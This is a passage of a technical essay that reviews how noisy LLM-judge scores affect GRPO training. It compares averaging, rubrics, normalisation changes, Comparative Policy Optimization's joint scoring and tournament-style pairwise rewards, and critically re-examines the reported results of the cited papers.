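In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the noise in a judge's scores with the spread of scores within a real group of responses. They were training agents to plan trips and write research reports, and later replaced the judge's separate scores with tournaments. For one example query, they had the judge score once each response in a group that the policy had produced during training, and used the standard deviation of these scores as the within-group spread. To measure the noise, they had the judge score every response many more times and checked how much its scores for the same response varied.

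Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a problem they call discriminative collapse. As the policy improves, its responses get scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and noise hides the real differences between them. The noise turned out to be comparable to the spread of scores within a group.

The noise model shows how serious this could be. The single-round scores already contain noise, so if s_r is their spread, the correlation between score and quality is

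$$\mathrm{corr}(r,q) = \sqrt{1-\frac{s_e^2}{s_r^2}}$$

If the noise is 80 percent of the spread, the correlation between scores and quality is 0.60. At 95 percent it is 0.31, and at 100 percent the scores carry no information about quality. The paper's text gives no ratio, and "comparable" could describe any of these cases.

The measurement covers a single query, chosen as an illustration, so it shows that the collapse can happen but not how often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also argue that the noise increases as responses converge, because the judge becomes uncertain. That is plausible, but one group at one point in training cannot show a trend. They list a preference for length among the sources of noise, although a steady preference would not appear as variation between repeated scores. They did not repeat the judge's comparisons for the same group, which would have shown whether comparing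 is steadier than scoring.

### Reducing the noise in each score

Better sample-wise scoring could reduce this problem, and the simplest method is to score each response several times and take the average. Averaging k independent scores reduces the noise from s_e to s_e/√k. With four scores, a noise of 0.05 falls to 0.025, and the chance of misordering A and B falls from 39 to 29 percent. With sixteen scores, that chance falls to 13 percent.

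*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested repeated scoring on 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission design problem, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring each solution five times. The reliability of a single score, roughly the share of its variance that comes from real differences between solutions, was 0.75. The reliability of the average of five scores was 0.94, as the noise model predicts. But reliability depends on how much the solutions differ in quality. With the same noise and half the standard deviation in quality, the model predicts a reliability of 0.43 for one score and 0.79 for the average of five. Responses in a GRPO group may well be closer in quality than those 20 solutions.

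Averaging also works better than turning off the randomness with greedy decoding. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs on the summaries, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a typical single run. Greedy decoding was slightly less accurate than a single run. It hides the noise by returning the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is wrong. Neither method removes a judge's sensitivity to wording, because the judge reads the same text in every run.

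An alternative that takes less compute is to read the judge's uncertainty directly from the probabilities it assigns to every possible score before outputting one. Suppose it gives replies A and B each a 60 percent chance of an 8, with the remaining 40 percent on a 9 for A and a 7 for B. Greedy decoding would score both replies 8, but their expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 8.4 and 7.6.

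Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the expected score predicted human preferences better than the greedy score in 92 of 120 tests. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored responses separately and picked the preferred one 79.3 percent of the time with expected scores and 72.2 percent with greedy scores. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88.0 and 84.0 percent. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. Greedy scores tied on 17 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 percent for Llama, and in about 70 percent of those ties the expected score was higher for the preferred response.

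The method works less well if the judge writes a critique first, because the critique largely determines the score and most of the probability then falls on a single number. For GPT-4o, a brief explanation cut the standard deviation of the score distribution from about 10 percent of the scale to 4 percent. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat greedy ones, although the best range for the scores depended on the judge and the dataset.

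Reward models that output a number directly avoid sampling noise. Li, Chang and colleagues used PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model trained on only 19,000 examples, as the reward for a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy reached an average grade of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. Sample-wise rewards can therefore work on open-ended text, at least when there is a reference answer to score against, which PrefBERT requires. But a score that never varies may still be wrong, and GRPO enlarges small consistent errors as well as random ones.

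### Splitting the judgment into a rubric

Another approach is to give the judge narrower questions. A rubric for the Sun Wukong prompt might include whether the reply explains the mark, responds to the user's denial and keeps the character's mischief. The judge scores each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. This addresses vague criteria as well as noise, because the judge answers the same questions about every reply to the prompt.

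*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors partly cancel across criteria. If each of M equally weighted criteria has noise with variance τ², their average has variance τ²/M. With ten criteria, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the reward's noise would have a standard deviation of 0.032. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a judge that scores a reply too high on one criterion may do the same on all the others. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.074.

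The travel-plan experiment supports rubrics only in part. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, a fixed rubric cut the variance caused by rewording from 1.57 to 0.82 for plans for eight people but raised it from 0.45 to 0.70 for plans for two. A checklist of yes-or-no questions did worse than a single overall score at both sizes. Zheng and colleagues also had the judge rate how well a plan served each traveller and decide how much each traveller should count. For eight travellers, the variance was 0.96 with the judge's own weights and 0.72 when everyone counted equally, so fixing the weights before scoring helped.

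### Changing the normalisation

A developer can keep the same scores and stop GRPO from enlarging their errors. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by response length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.

The original concern was mathematics, where an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it gives the problem a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. The weight is 2 if the policy solves the problem half the time and 4.6 if it solves it 5 or 95 percent of the time. Very easy and very hard problems therefore count more than those in between. With a judge's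 scores, the division gives more weight to prompts whose responses are nearly alike, where noise also matters most.

Dropping the division reduces the influence of those prompts but doesn't change the order of the responses. In the running example, A's score of 0.72 still puts it last, with an advantage of −0.045. Noise also keeps a minimum spread in every group's scores. In the noise table, the scores in the bottom row are almost pure noise, yet that group would still influence the policy 46 percent as strongly as the group in the top row. And if the spread narrows in every group at once, dropping the division may achieve little, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates whatever the size of the advantages.

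Experiments give mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses the same noise model to argue that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a reward model trained on preferences, dropping the division raised the policy's win rate in creative writing from 61.1 to 68.1 percent, as judged by GPT-4o. When the reward also favoured diversity, the same change slightly lowered the win rate, from 69.7 to 68.8 percent. The change made little difference on mathematics, where the rewards had no noise.

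Results from other studies are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found an average gain of 0.06 in how faithfully a model expressed its uncertainty. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics improved by 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs, about as much as a change of random seed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools in a required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76 percent of its outputs had the correct format, but without the division, none did.

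Liu, Dong and colleagues propose a different change, GDPO, for training with several rewards. Suppose two replies can each earn one point for wit and one for explaining the mark. If the first earns nothing, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (dividing by G − 1 in the variance), whether the second earns one point or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so the second reply gets 0.71 for meeting one criterion and 1.41 for meeting both. Finally, GDPO normalises across the whole batch to keep the advantages at a steady size.

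On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76 to 81 percent. *PAPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to a correctness reward and a rubric reward, and compares rubric scores only among correct responses.

GDPO preserves distinctions between criteria, but it could amplify the noise in a judge's scores. Suppose the four replies score 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 for language. GDPO turns these into advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so a difference of 0.01 that may be noise counts as much as a large difference in wit. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and code, where programs could check the outputs, so this problem did not arise in their experiments.

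### The argument for comparison

Advocates of group-wise scoring change what they ask of the judge instead of repairing its scores. Their argument is short:

1. Judges order responses more reliably than they score them.
2. Training needs only the order.
3. Therefore, training should derive rewards from comparisons.

The first premise, that comparisons are more stable than independent scores, depends on the judge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take it from research in decision theory, but language models may not behave the same way. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o did better when it compared two responses than when it scored them separately, while smaller judges often did worse. Comparisons can be noisy too. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked Qwen3 which of two conversations was better, or whether they were tied, it gave the same answer on all three runs in only 61 percent of cases.

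Ordinary GRPO uses the distances between scores as well as their order, so the second premise does not describe it. With the original scores, reply A got three times B's advantage because it was three times as far above the mean. The premise is therefore a proposal to discard those distances, and its appeal depends on how noisy they are.

Even if both premises hold, comparison has to outperform improved scores that use similar compute. Scoring 16 responses 16 times each takes 256 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 240, and the judge has to read two responses in each call.

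## Scoring a whole group in one judgement: Comparative Policy Optimization

A judge model can compare 16 responses in one call if they are all in the same prompt, whereas scoring them separately takes 16 calls. Ye and colleagues at Alibaba judge each group in a single call in Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), which they released in August 2025 and published in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

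For the Sun Wukong prompt, the judge receives the character's profile, the scene, the dialogue so far and the policy's numbered responses. The instructions list seven criteria: inventive plot, coherent plot, continuity of topic, consistency of character, emotional development, immersion and interaction with the user. The judge has to form a standard of quality from the context, then analyse, compare and score the responses. It returns a written analysis, a rank and a score from 0 to 1 for each response. Under the instructions, scores should reflect the differences between responses, and the judge should сseverely penalise long responses.

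Only the score enters the reward. The rank can still influence it, because the judge writes the rank first.

### The reward formula

Given the evaluation criteria I, one call to the reward model R produces all G rewards together:

$$(r_1,\dots,r_G) = R(y_1,\dots,y_G \mid I)$$

Ye and colleagues then add a penalty for length. They set a maximum of 128 tokens and a buffer of 60 below it, so the penalty starts at 68 tokens:

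$$p(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 68 \\ \dfrac{68-|y|}{128} & 68 < |y| \le 128 \\ -1 & |y| > 128 \end{cases}$$

The final reward is the sum, clipped to the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_i^{\text{final}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(r_i + p(y_i),\,0,\,1\big)$$

A 100-token reply that scores 0.90 loses 0.25 for length and ends up with 0.65, below a 60-token reply that scored 0.70. The penalty is 0.47 at 128 tokens and rises to 1 at 129, which makes the reward 0 however good the reply is.

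From here on, everything is ordinary GRPO.

Ye and colleagues give an example with three replies for the character Furina. Scored separately, the replies get 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, which GRPO turns into advantages of −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. Scored together, they get 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 from best to worst, which become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The wider spread of the joint scores doesn't affect these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Joint scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would have produced the same ones. Joint scoring therefore helps GRPO only if it gets the order of the replies, or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, more nearly right.

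### The idea's origin in text evaluation

Scoring texts together is older than CPO. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) observed that people rate a text partly by comparing it with others, while language-model judges had only the criteria to go by. *BatchEval* put ten texts into one prompt and had GPT-4 analyse all of them before scoring any. It repeated this for five rounds, with new batches each round, and averaged the scores. The texts in a batch answered different prompts, and the scores were used only for evaluation, not for training.

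On a dialogue benchmark, these joint scores had an average correlation of 0.752 with human ratings. The best method that scored texts separately reached 0.682, or 0.700 with worked examples in its prompt, even though it averaged 20 readings per text. On generated stories, the correlations were 0.589 for joint scores and 0.529 for separate ones. When Yuan and colleagues deleted 5 percent of the tokens in the texts and replaced another 5 percent with synonyms, the correlation fell from 0.703 to 0.594 for separate scores but only from 0.750 to 0.747 for joint ones.

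They also varied the procedure one element at a time on the dialogue benchmark.

| Procedure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Analyse all texts, then score all, in batches of mixed quality | 0.752 |
| The same, with whole-number scores | 0.739 |
| The same, with a ranking before the scores | 0.734 |
| The same, with random batches | 0.731 |
| Analyse and score one text after another | 0.728 |
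| The same as the first row, with batches of similar quality | 0.671 |

CPO resembles the weaker variants in three ways. First, its judge ranks before it scores. Yuan and colleagues suspected that a judge relies too much on a ranking it has already written, and when they deleted the ranking and asked for new scores, the correlation recovered to 0.751. Second, CPO's output format has the judge write the analysis, rank and score of the first response before it writes anything about the second, much like scoring one text after another. Third, the responses in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so they may well be similar in quality, and batches of similar texts did slightly worse than separate scoring.

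Accuracy also depends on the number of texts in a batch. When Yuan and colleagues tried batches of 1, 2, 5 and 10, accuracy generally rose at first and then fell. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only batches of two or three helped. Current judges can handle much longer prompts, so the best batch size has probably grown, but the experiment didn't test groups as large as CPO's 16.

### Errors that cancel

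The poor result for batches of similar quality is less worrying for GRPO. Yuan and colleagues link it to what they call batch bias, the average difference between the scores a batch gets in one call and the scores the same texts get over all rounds. For example, a judge that reads ten good texts together might mark them all too low. This lowers the correlation across a whole dataset because scores from different batches are less comparable. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so a shift that affects the whole group does no harm.

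The noise model can express this if its error has two parts. Let b be the judge's strictness or leniency in one call, and let e_i be an error that affects only response i. In a joint call all responses share the same b, while in separate calls each has its own b_i. The difference between two scores is then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{joint:}\quad r_i - r_j &= (q_i - q_j) + (e_i - e_j) \\ \text{separate:}\quad r_i - r_j &= (q_i - q_j) + (e_i - e_j) + (b_i - b_j) \end{aligned}$$

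If the errors are independent, with standard deviations s_e and s_b, the noise in the difference has variance 2s_e² in the joint call and 2(s_e² + s_b²) in separate calls.

If s_b is 0.04 and s_e is 0.03, separate scores have a total noise of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, and joint scores have an effective noise of 0.03. For replies A and B, which differ by 0.02, the chance of the wrong order falls from 39 to 32 percent. For a gap of 0.10, it falls from 8 to 1 percent. Joint scoring therefore removes most ordering errors when the difference is already fairly clear, but replies as close as A and B are still often put in the wrong order.

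How much this helps depends on how large b is. If vague instructions make the judge too generous in every call, separate scores all rise by the same amount and GRPO already removes the error. Only strictness that changes from call to call adds noise, either because the judge samples a different critique or because the response itself leads to a different one. Ye and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0 when they scored replies for two other training methods, which removes most of the sampling, so in those runs, at least, much of any benefit must have come from something else.

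The derivation also assumes that e_i stays the same when the judge reads 16 responses at once. If the longer prompt raised s_e from 0.03 to above 0.05, joint scoring would be the noisier method in this example. The judge's preference for long replies also does not cancel.

Joint scoring may also make the judgement more accurate. *GRRM* (2026), which applies group scoring to machine translation, argues that a plausible but wrong translation is easier to spot next to good ones. Its scores have meaning only within a group, so they can reflect small differences in style when the translations are nearly equal and serious errors when they are not.

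### Agreement with human scores

Ye and colleagues tested joint scoring directly, using 50 dialogue contexts. The policy wrote five replies to each context, and people and three judges scored them. Each judge scored the replies both separately and together.

| Judge | Correlation with people, separate scores | Correlation with people, joint scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.58 |
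| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The paper describes these as improvements of 25, 15 and 21 percent, but those figures are differences between the correlation coefficients. The relative increases are 57, 35 and 70 percent. With 250 replies, each coefficient has a sampling error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06, so even the smallest gain is probably real. These gains are the paper's best evidence that joint scoring improves the reward.

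The test matches the training conditions only loosely. Training used groups of 16, and a judge that scores five replies well may score 16 less reliably. The judge used in training, Qwen2.5-72B, also gained the least. DeepSeek-R1, which gained the most in absolute terms, is the only one of the three that reasons at length before answering, so it can compare all the replies before it writes the first score.

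The comparison with human scores may also have favoured joint scoring. If the annotators saw the five replies side by side, their own scores were comparative, and a judge working the same way would agree with them more. Ye and colleagues do not say how the annotators saw the replies. They also say that joint scores are more stable, but did not measure this by scoring the same group repeatedly.

Reward models that output numbers make it possible to compare joint and separate scoring without sampling noise. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of such a model for questions about images and videos. One reads all the responses in a single pass and outputs a score for each, and the other reads them one at a time. Starting from Molmo2-4B, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 54.0 percent with separate scoring and 64.8 percent with joint scoring. Starting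 from Qwen3-VL-4B, the gain was smaller, from 63.0 to 65.1 percent. There, joint scoring was better by 9 and 7 points on the two benchmarks that ask for the best of four responses, but worse on three others, which all compare two responses about an image.

Because there is no sampling noise to remove, the benefit must come from seeing the other responses, although it clearly depends on the model and the task. The comparison is also uneven, because the model reads from left to right and scores the first response before it has seen any other. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to keep the model from favoring particular positions. In GRPO training, validation rewards rose steadily with the joint reward model, while runs with the separate one were unstable and often failed to converge.

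### Benchmark results

A reward that agrees better with people should train a better policy. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned three models to imitate role-play dialogues and stories. They then trained each by reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user, once with separate scores (GRPO) and once with joint scores (CPO).

The evaluation used two existing benchmarks, CharacterEval and the Chinese part of CharacterBench, in which trained scoring models grade single replies. CharacterEval has 4,564 test examples with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. CharacterBench covers 11 dimensions, from memory to morality.

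| Base model | Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterEval | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterBench | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

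CPO beats GRPO in every row, which would be unlikely if the reward made no difference. But the gains are only 0.01 to 0.08 points. On CharacterEval, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA-3-8B score the same after CPO as they did before reinforcement learning, so CPO comes out ahead for these two models only because GRPO lowered their scores slightly. The results include no estimate of how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

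The scores on individual dimensions are more informative than the averages. The judge's instructions put the reply's appeal to the user first, but Qwen2.5-7B's engagement score on CharacterBench was 3.13 before training, 3.12 with GRPO and 3.11 with CPO. Human-likeness was lower with CPO (2.84) than with GRPO (2.94). The improvement came from qualities that are easier to check, such as remembering the conversation (from 3.29 to 3.44) and behaving in character (from 3.14 to 3.38). Either the policy did not become more engaging, or the benchmark's scoring model cannot detect the change.

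### CharacterArena and human readers

Both benchmarks grade replies to conversations the policy did not take part in. To evaluate whole conversations, Ye and colleagues built CharacterArena. Two models each play the same character in the same scene for 15 turns with the same simulated user. DeepSeek-R1 then reads both dialogues in random order and decides which would make a user more eager to keep talking. Each pair of models plays 50 scenes.

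| Base model | CPO against GRPO | CPO against the starting model | GRPO against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 54% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68% | 66% | 68% |

The effect looks much larger in these win rates than in the benchmarks. With 50 scenes, a win rate has a sampling error of about 7 points, so 68 percent is good evidence of a difference, while 58 percent is weak. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are odd because CPO clearly beat GRPO and GRPO clearly beat the starting model, but CPO beat the starting model in only 54 percent of the scenes.

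The arena is also close to the training conditions. It uses the same 294 character profiles as training, and its judge rewards many of the same qualities as the training judge, such as plot twists, immersion and questions that draw the user in. A policy that learned to score well with one language model by using these devices would probably score well with the other too. The arena results therefore show how well CPO achieves its training goal on familiar characters, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

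The better check is the human evaluation, in which three graduate students compared 50 pairs of dialogues from the Qwen2.5-7B models for each match-up. Ye and colleagues dropped any pair on which all three gave different verdicts. CPO won 54 percent of the comparisons with GRPO, lost 39 percent and tied the rest. Against the starting model, it won 58 percent and lost 36 percent.

The percentages imply that CPO had 25 wins and 18 losses against GRPO. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in three. Against the starting model, CPO had 29 wins and 18 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The human results agree with the arena's, but on their own they do not establish that readers prefer CPO.

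Ye and colleagues note that the human win rates are lower than the arena's, though this is true mainly of the comparison with the starting model. With ties counted as half a win, people preferred CPO to GRPO in 58 percent of cases, the same share as DeepSeek-R1 did. They preferred CPO to the starting model in 61 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Agreement among the students was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.473, which is higher than most of the values for ordinary chatbot requests.

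To check the arena's judge, Ye and colleagues had five people label each of 200 dialogue pairs and took the majority verdict as correct. All three judges were less accurate when the labellers agreed less.

| Labellers who agreed | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 73.9% | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 43.5% | 39.1% | 34.8% |

The percentages fit groups of 92, 80 and 23 pairs, which would give DeepSeek-R1 an overall accuracy of about 65 percent. Some decline is inevitable, because the majority verdict is itself uncertain when two of five people dissent. The top row is more concerning, because DeepSeek-R1 was judging by comparison and still chose differently in about a quarter of the cases where all five people agreed. If its mistakes were random, they would pull win rates towards 50 percent and understate CPO's lead. But people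 saw a smaller lead over the starting model than DeepSeek-R1 did, so it may share some of the training judge's preferences.

### Other training methods

If joint scores are better, they should also help algorithms other than GRPO. Ye and colleagues tried two that train on a fixed set of responses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring of 16 responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Both use the scores only to pick responses, so the sizes of the gaps between scores do not matter.

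| Base model and method | CharacterEval, separate | CharacterEval, joint | CharacterBench, separate | CharacterBench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejection sampling | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 3.29 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, rejection sampling | 3.08 | 3.06 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, DPO | 3.44 | 3.49 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

The gain of 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B with DPO is the largest effect of joint scoring on either benchmark. In CharacterArena, DPO with joint scores also beat DPO with separate scores in 78 percent of scenes for Qwen2.5-7B and 80 percent for LLaMA-3-8B. Joint scores did not consistently help rejection sampling, and with LLaMA-3-8B they made it slightly worse on both benchmarks, contrary to Ye and colleagues' claim that joint scoring consistently improves every method. DPO may benefit more because it uses the worst response as well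 as the best, and a judge may find it easier to spot a bad reply among 16 than to pick the best of several good ones.

DPO with joint scores also outscored CPO on both benchmarks, by 0.11 and 0.05 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.29 and 0.18 for LLaMA-3-8B. For LLaMA-3-8B, even DPO with separate scores outscored CPO. Based on the benchmarks alone, a developer would choose DPO, the simpler offline method.

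The result is reversed in CharacterArena, where CPO beat DPO with joint scores in about two-thirds of scenes for both base models. The arena's results also do not form a consistent ranking. For LLaMA-3-8B, DPO with joint scores beat DPO with separate scores in 80 percent of scenes, DPO with separate scores beat GRPO in 68 percent, and GRPO beat DPO with joint scores in 71 percent.

### Response length

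Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO's benchmark scores are partly due to length. The DPO models' replies grew until they averaged 128 tokens, the maximum allowed, and language-model evaluators tend to favour longer text. For the average to equal the maximum, nearly every reply must have reached it, so many were probably cut off.

CPO has the same weakness without its length penalty. When Ye and colleagues removed the penalty, the average response reached the limit within a few training steps. With the penalty, which is a fixed formula, length stayed under control throughout training. The judge's instructions called for severe punishment of long replies, and its prompt included the shorter alternatives, but its scores evidently still rewarded length.

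The penalty also makes it harder to say what caused CPO's gains. Ye and colleagues present it as part of CPO but also state that all the baselines used the same experimental configuration, so it is unclear whether the GRPO runs included it. If they did not, some of the difference between GRPO and CPO could come from controlling length. A run with separate scores and the same explicit penalty would settle the question.

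## Tournaments among a policy's own responses

Joint scoring puts the whole group into one prompt, and Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy eventually falls as a batch grows. Tournaments keep prompts short by having the judge compare only two or a few responses at a time. A formula then turns the results into one reward per response. Each judgement is simpler, but a group needs several of them, and the designer has to decide which responses to compare and how much each win counts.

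### The round robin

In a round robin, every response to a prompt meets every other one. The reward for response i is its win rate within the group,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

where the indicator equals 1 if the judge prefers y_i to y_j and 0 otherwise. That takes 6 matches for the four Sun Wukong replies, 28 for eight replies and 120 for sixteen.

If the judge ranks the four replies consistently from A to D, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the judge makes one mistake and prefers D to A, A's win rate falls to 2/3 and D's rises to 1/3, while B and C keep theirs. The advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. A still gets a positive advantage, whereas a single low score put it last when the judge scored the replies separately. Part of the difference is that the round robin judges A three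 times instead of once.

The Ling 2.0 language models, which have up to a trillion parameters, were trained on subjective tasks with a round robin called Group Arena Reward. A generative reward model judges the matches using rubrics for qualities such as creativity and emotional resonance, and each response's accumulated results become its reward. The models' benchmark scores reflect the whole training pipeline, so they don't show how much the round robin contributed.

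In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on groups of eight images. When reward models scored each image separately, the scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. Training with HPSv2 made the colours oversaturated, and training with UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO amplifying small score differences, which they call an "illusory advantage".

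They then replaced the scores with win rates. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image shows what the prompt asked for. The original model scored 61.30, the best run trained on separate scores reached 63.62, and the run trained on win rates reached 69.46. The largest gains were in writing legible text inside the image (from 34.4 to 47.1) and in logical relations (from 32.1 to 44.1). The win-rate run also did better on three measures of image quality that none of the runs had trained on.

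The comparison changes the judge model as well as the reward formula, because UnifiedReward-Think made the pairwise judgments and a different model gave the separate scores. The same generator also produced both the training prompts and the benchmark prompts. On T2I-CompBench, an older benchmark with its own prompts, the lead over the best result from separate scores was 1.65 points.

Wang and colleagues also argue that win rates help by spreading the rewards between 0 and 1. GRPO cancels that benefit when it divides by the group's standard deviation, just as it does for joint scores. If eight images are equally good and the judge in effect picks each winner at random, the win rates will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks the images consistently. GRPO gives the two groups equal influence. Without the division, the random group would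 have 58 percent as much influence as the consistent one.

### Random pairs and rings

The number of matches in a round robin grows quickly with group size. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these matches when training role-play models by splitting the group at random into pairs. Each response is in only one match, so eight responses need four matches.

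With one match each, a response's reward depends heavily on its opponent. If A meets B and C meets D, training rewards C and penalises B, although B is better. But B wins in two of the three possible ways to pair the four responses. Averaged over all three, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same as in the round robin. Random pairing therefore gives the right reward on average, but with more noise in each step.

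To reduce errors, the judge reads each pair twice, with the order swapped. If its two verdicts contradict each other, both responses are left out of the update. If a judge is wrong in 30 percent of readings, independently each time, it will be right twice in 49 percent of pairs, wrong twice in 9 percent and inconsistent in 42 percent, so 84 percent of the remaining verdicts will be correct. A judge that always picked the first response would contradict itself every time and have no influence on training.

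The loser of a consistent match gets a fixed negative reward. The shortest winning response in the group gets the largest reward, and longer winners get less in inverse proportion to their length, so a winner twice as long gets half as much.

Cao and colleagues add a second reward for diversity. An embedding model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. Responses far from the average of their subgroup get a bonus of up to 1 before weighting. If three Sun Wukong replies make similar jokes and one is tender, the tender reply gets the largest bonus. The bonus is zero when all the responses in the subgroup are too alike.

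They trained three small models. In the table, style measures how well replies match the character's way of speaking, consistency is the average of three CharacterEval dimensions, and clusters is the number of groups when replies to the same prompts are grouped by meaning.

| Base model | Training | Style | Consistency | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 4.04 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| | GRPO | 4.88 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
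| | pairs and diversity | 4.99 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 3.21 | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| | GRPO | 4.81 | 2.70 | 2.39 |
| | pairs and diversity | 4.94 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | none | 3.38 | 2.51 | 3.53 |
| | GRPO | 4.80 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
| | pairs and diversity | 4.97 | 2.83 | 2.04 |

The new method beats GRPO throughout, though only slightly on style, where GRPO's scores were already near the maximum. Its responses are more varied than GRPO's but less varied than those of the untrained models. The quality of basic answers rose from 2.51 to 2.60 and from 2.44 to 2.82 for the two larger models, but fell from 2.99 to 2.25 for the smallest.

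A run on Qwen2.5-3B without the diversity bonus best shows the effect of comparison alone. Its style score was 4.97 against GRPO's 4.88, its basic answers scored 2.81 against 2.51, and it produced slightly fewer clusters, 1.84 against 1.98. Comparison seems to have improved quality modestly, while the extra variety came from the diversity bonus. Cao and colleagues' own test of the pairwise reward is less informative. When they replaced it with separate scores but kept the bonus, the policy produced 7.67 clusters but scored only 4.22 on style, well below ordinary GRPO, apparently because the bonus overwhelmed the scores.

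A ring gives each response two matches instead of one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open language model, describes the method for groups of 16. The judge compares response 1 with response 2, response 2 with response 3, and so on, then response 16 with response 1. The judge sees each response first in one match and second in the other, which evens out a preference for either position without extra calls. With 128 prompts per step, the ring takes 2,048 judge calls, whereas a round robin would take 15,360.

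NVIDIA's judge scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's reward is the average of its scores from two matches. If the scores in a match are equal, the ranking breaks the tie by raising one and lowering the other by up to 2.5 points. Two responses that both scored 3 can end up with 5.5 and 0.5, a gap of 5 points, while unequal scores differ by at most 4.

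The results of a ring also depend on which replies are matched. In a ring that runs A, C, B, D, reply B would win both its matches and C would lose both, although B is only one rank better than C. Scores reduce this problem because a loser can still score well. Another solution is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results, so that a win against a strong opponent counts for more. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) does this with an incomplete set of matches and counts a tie as half a win. It uses the judge only for groups in which a programmatic check gives every response the same reward, such as when all the answers to a mathematical problem are correct.

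### Seeded single elimination

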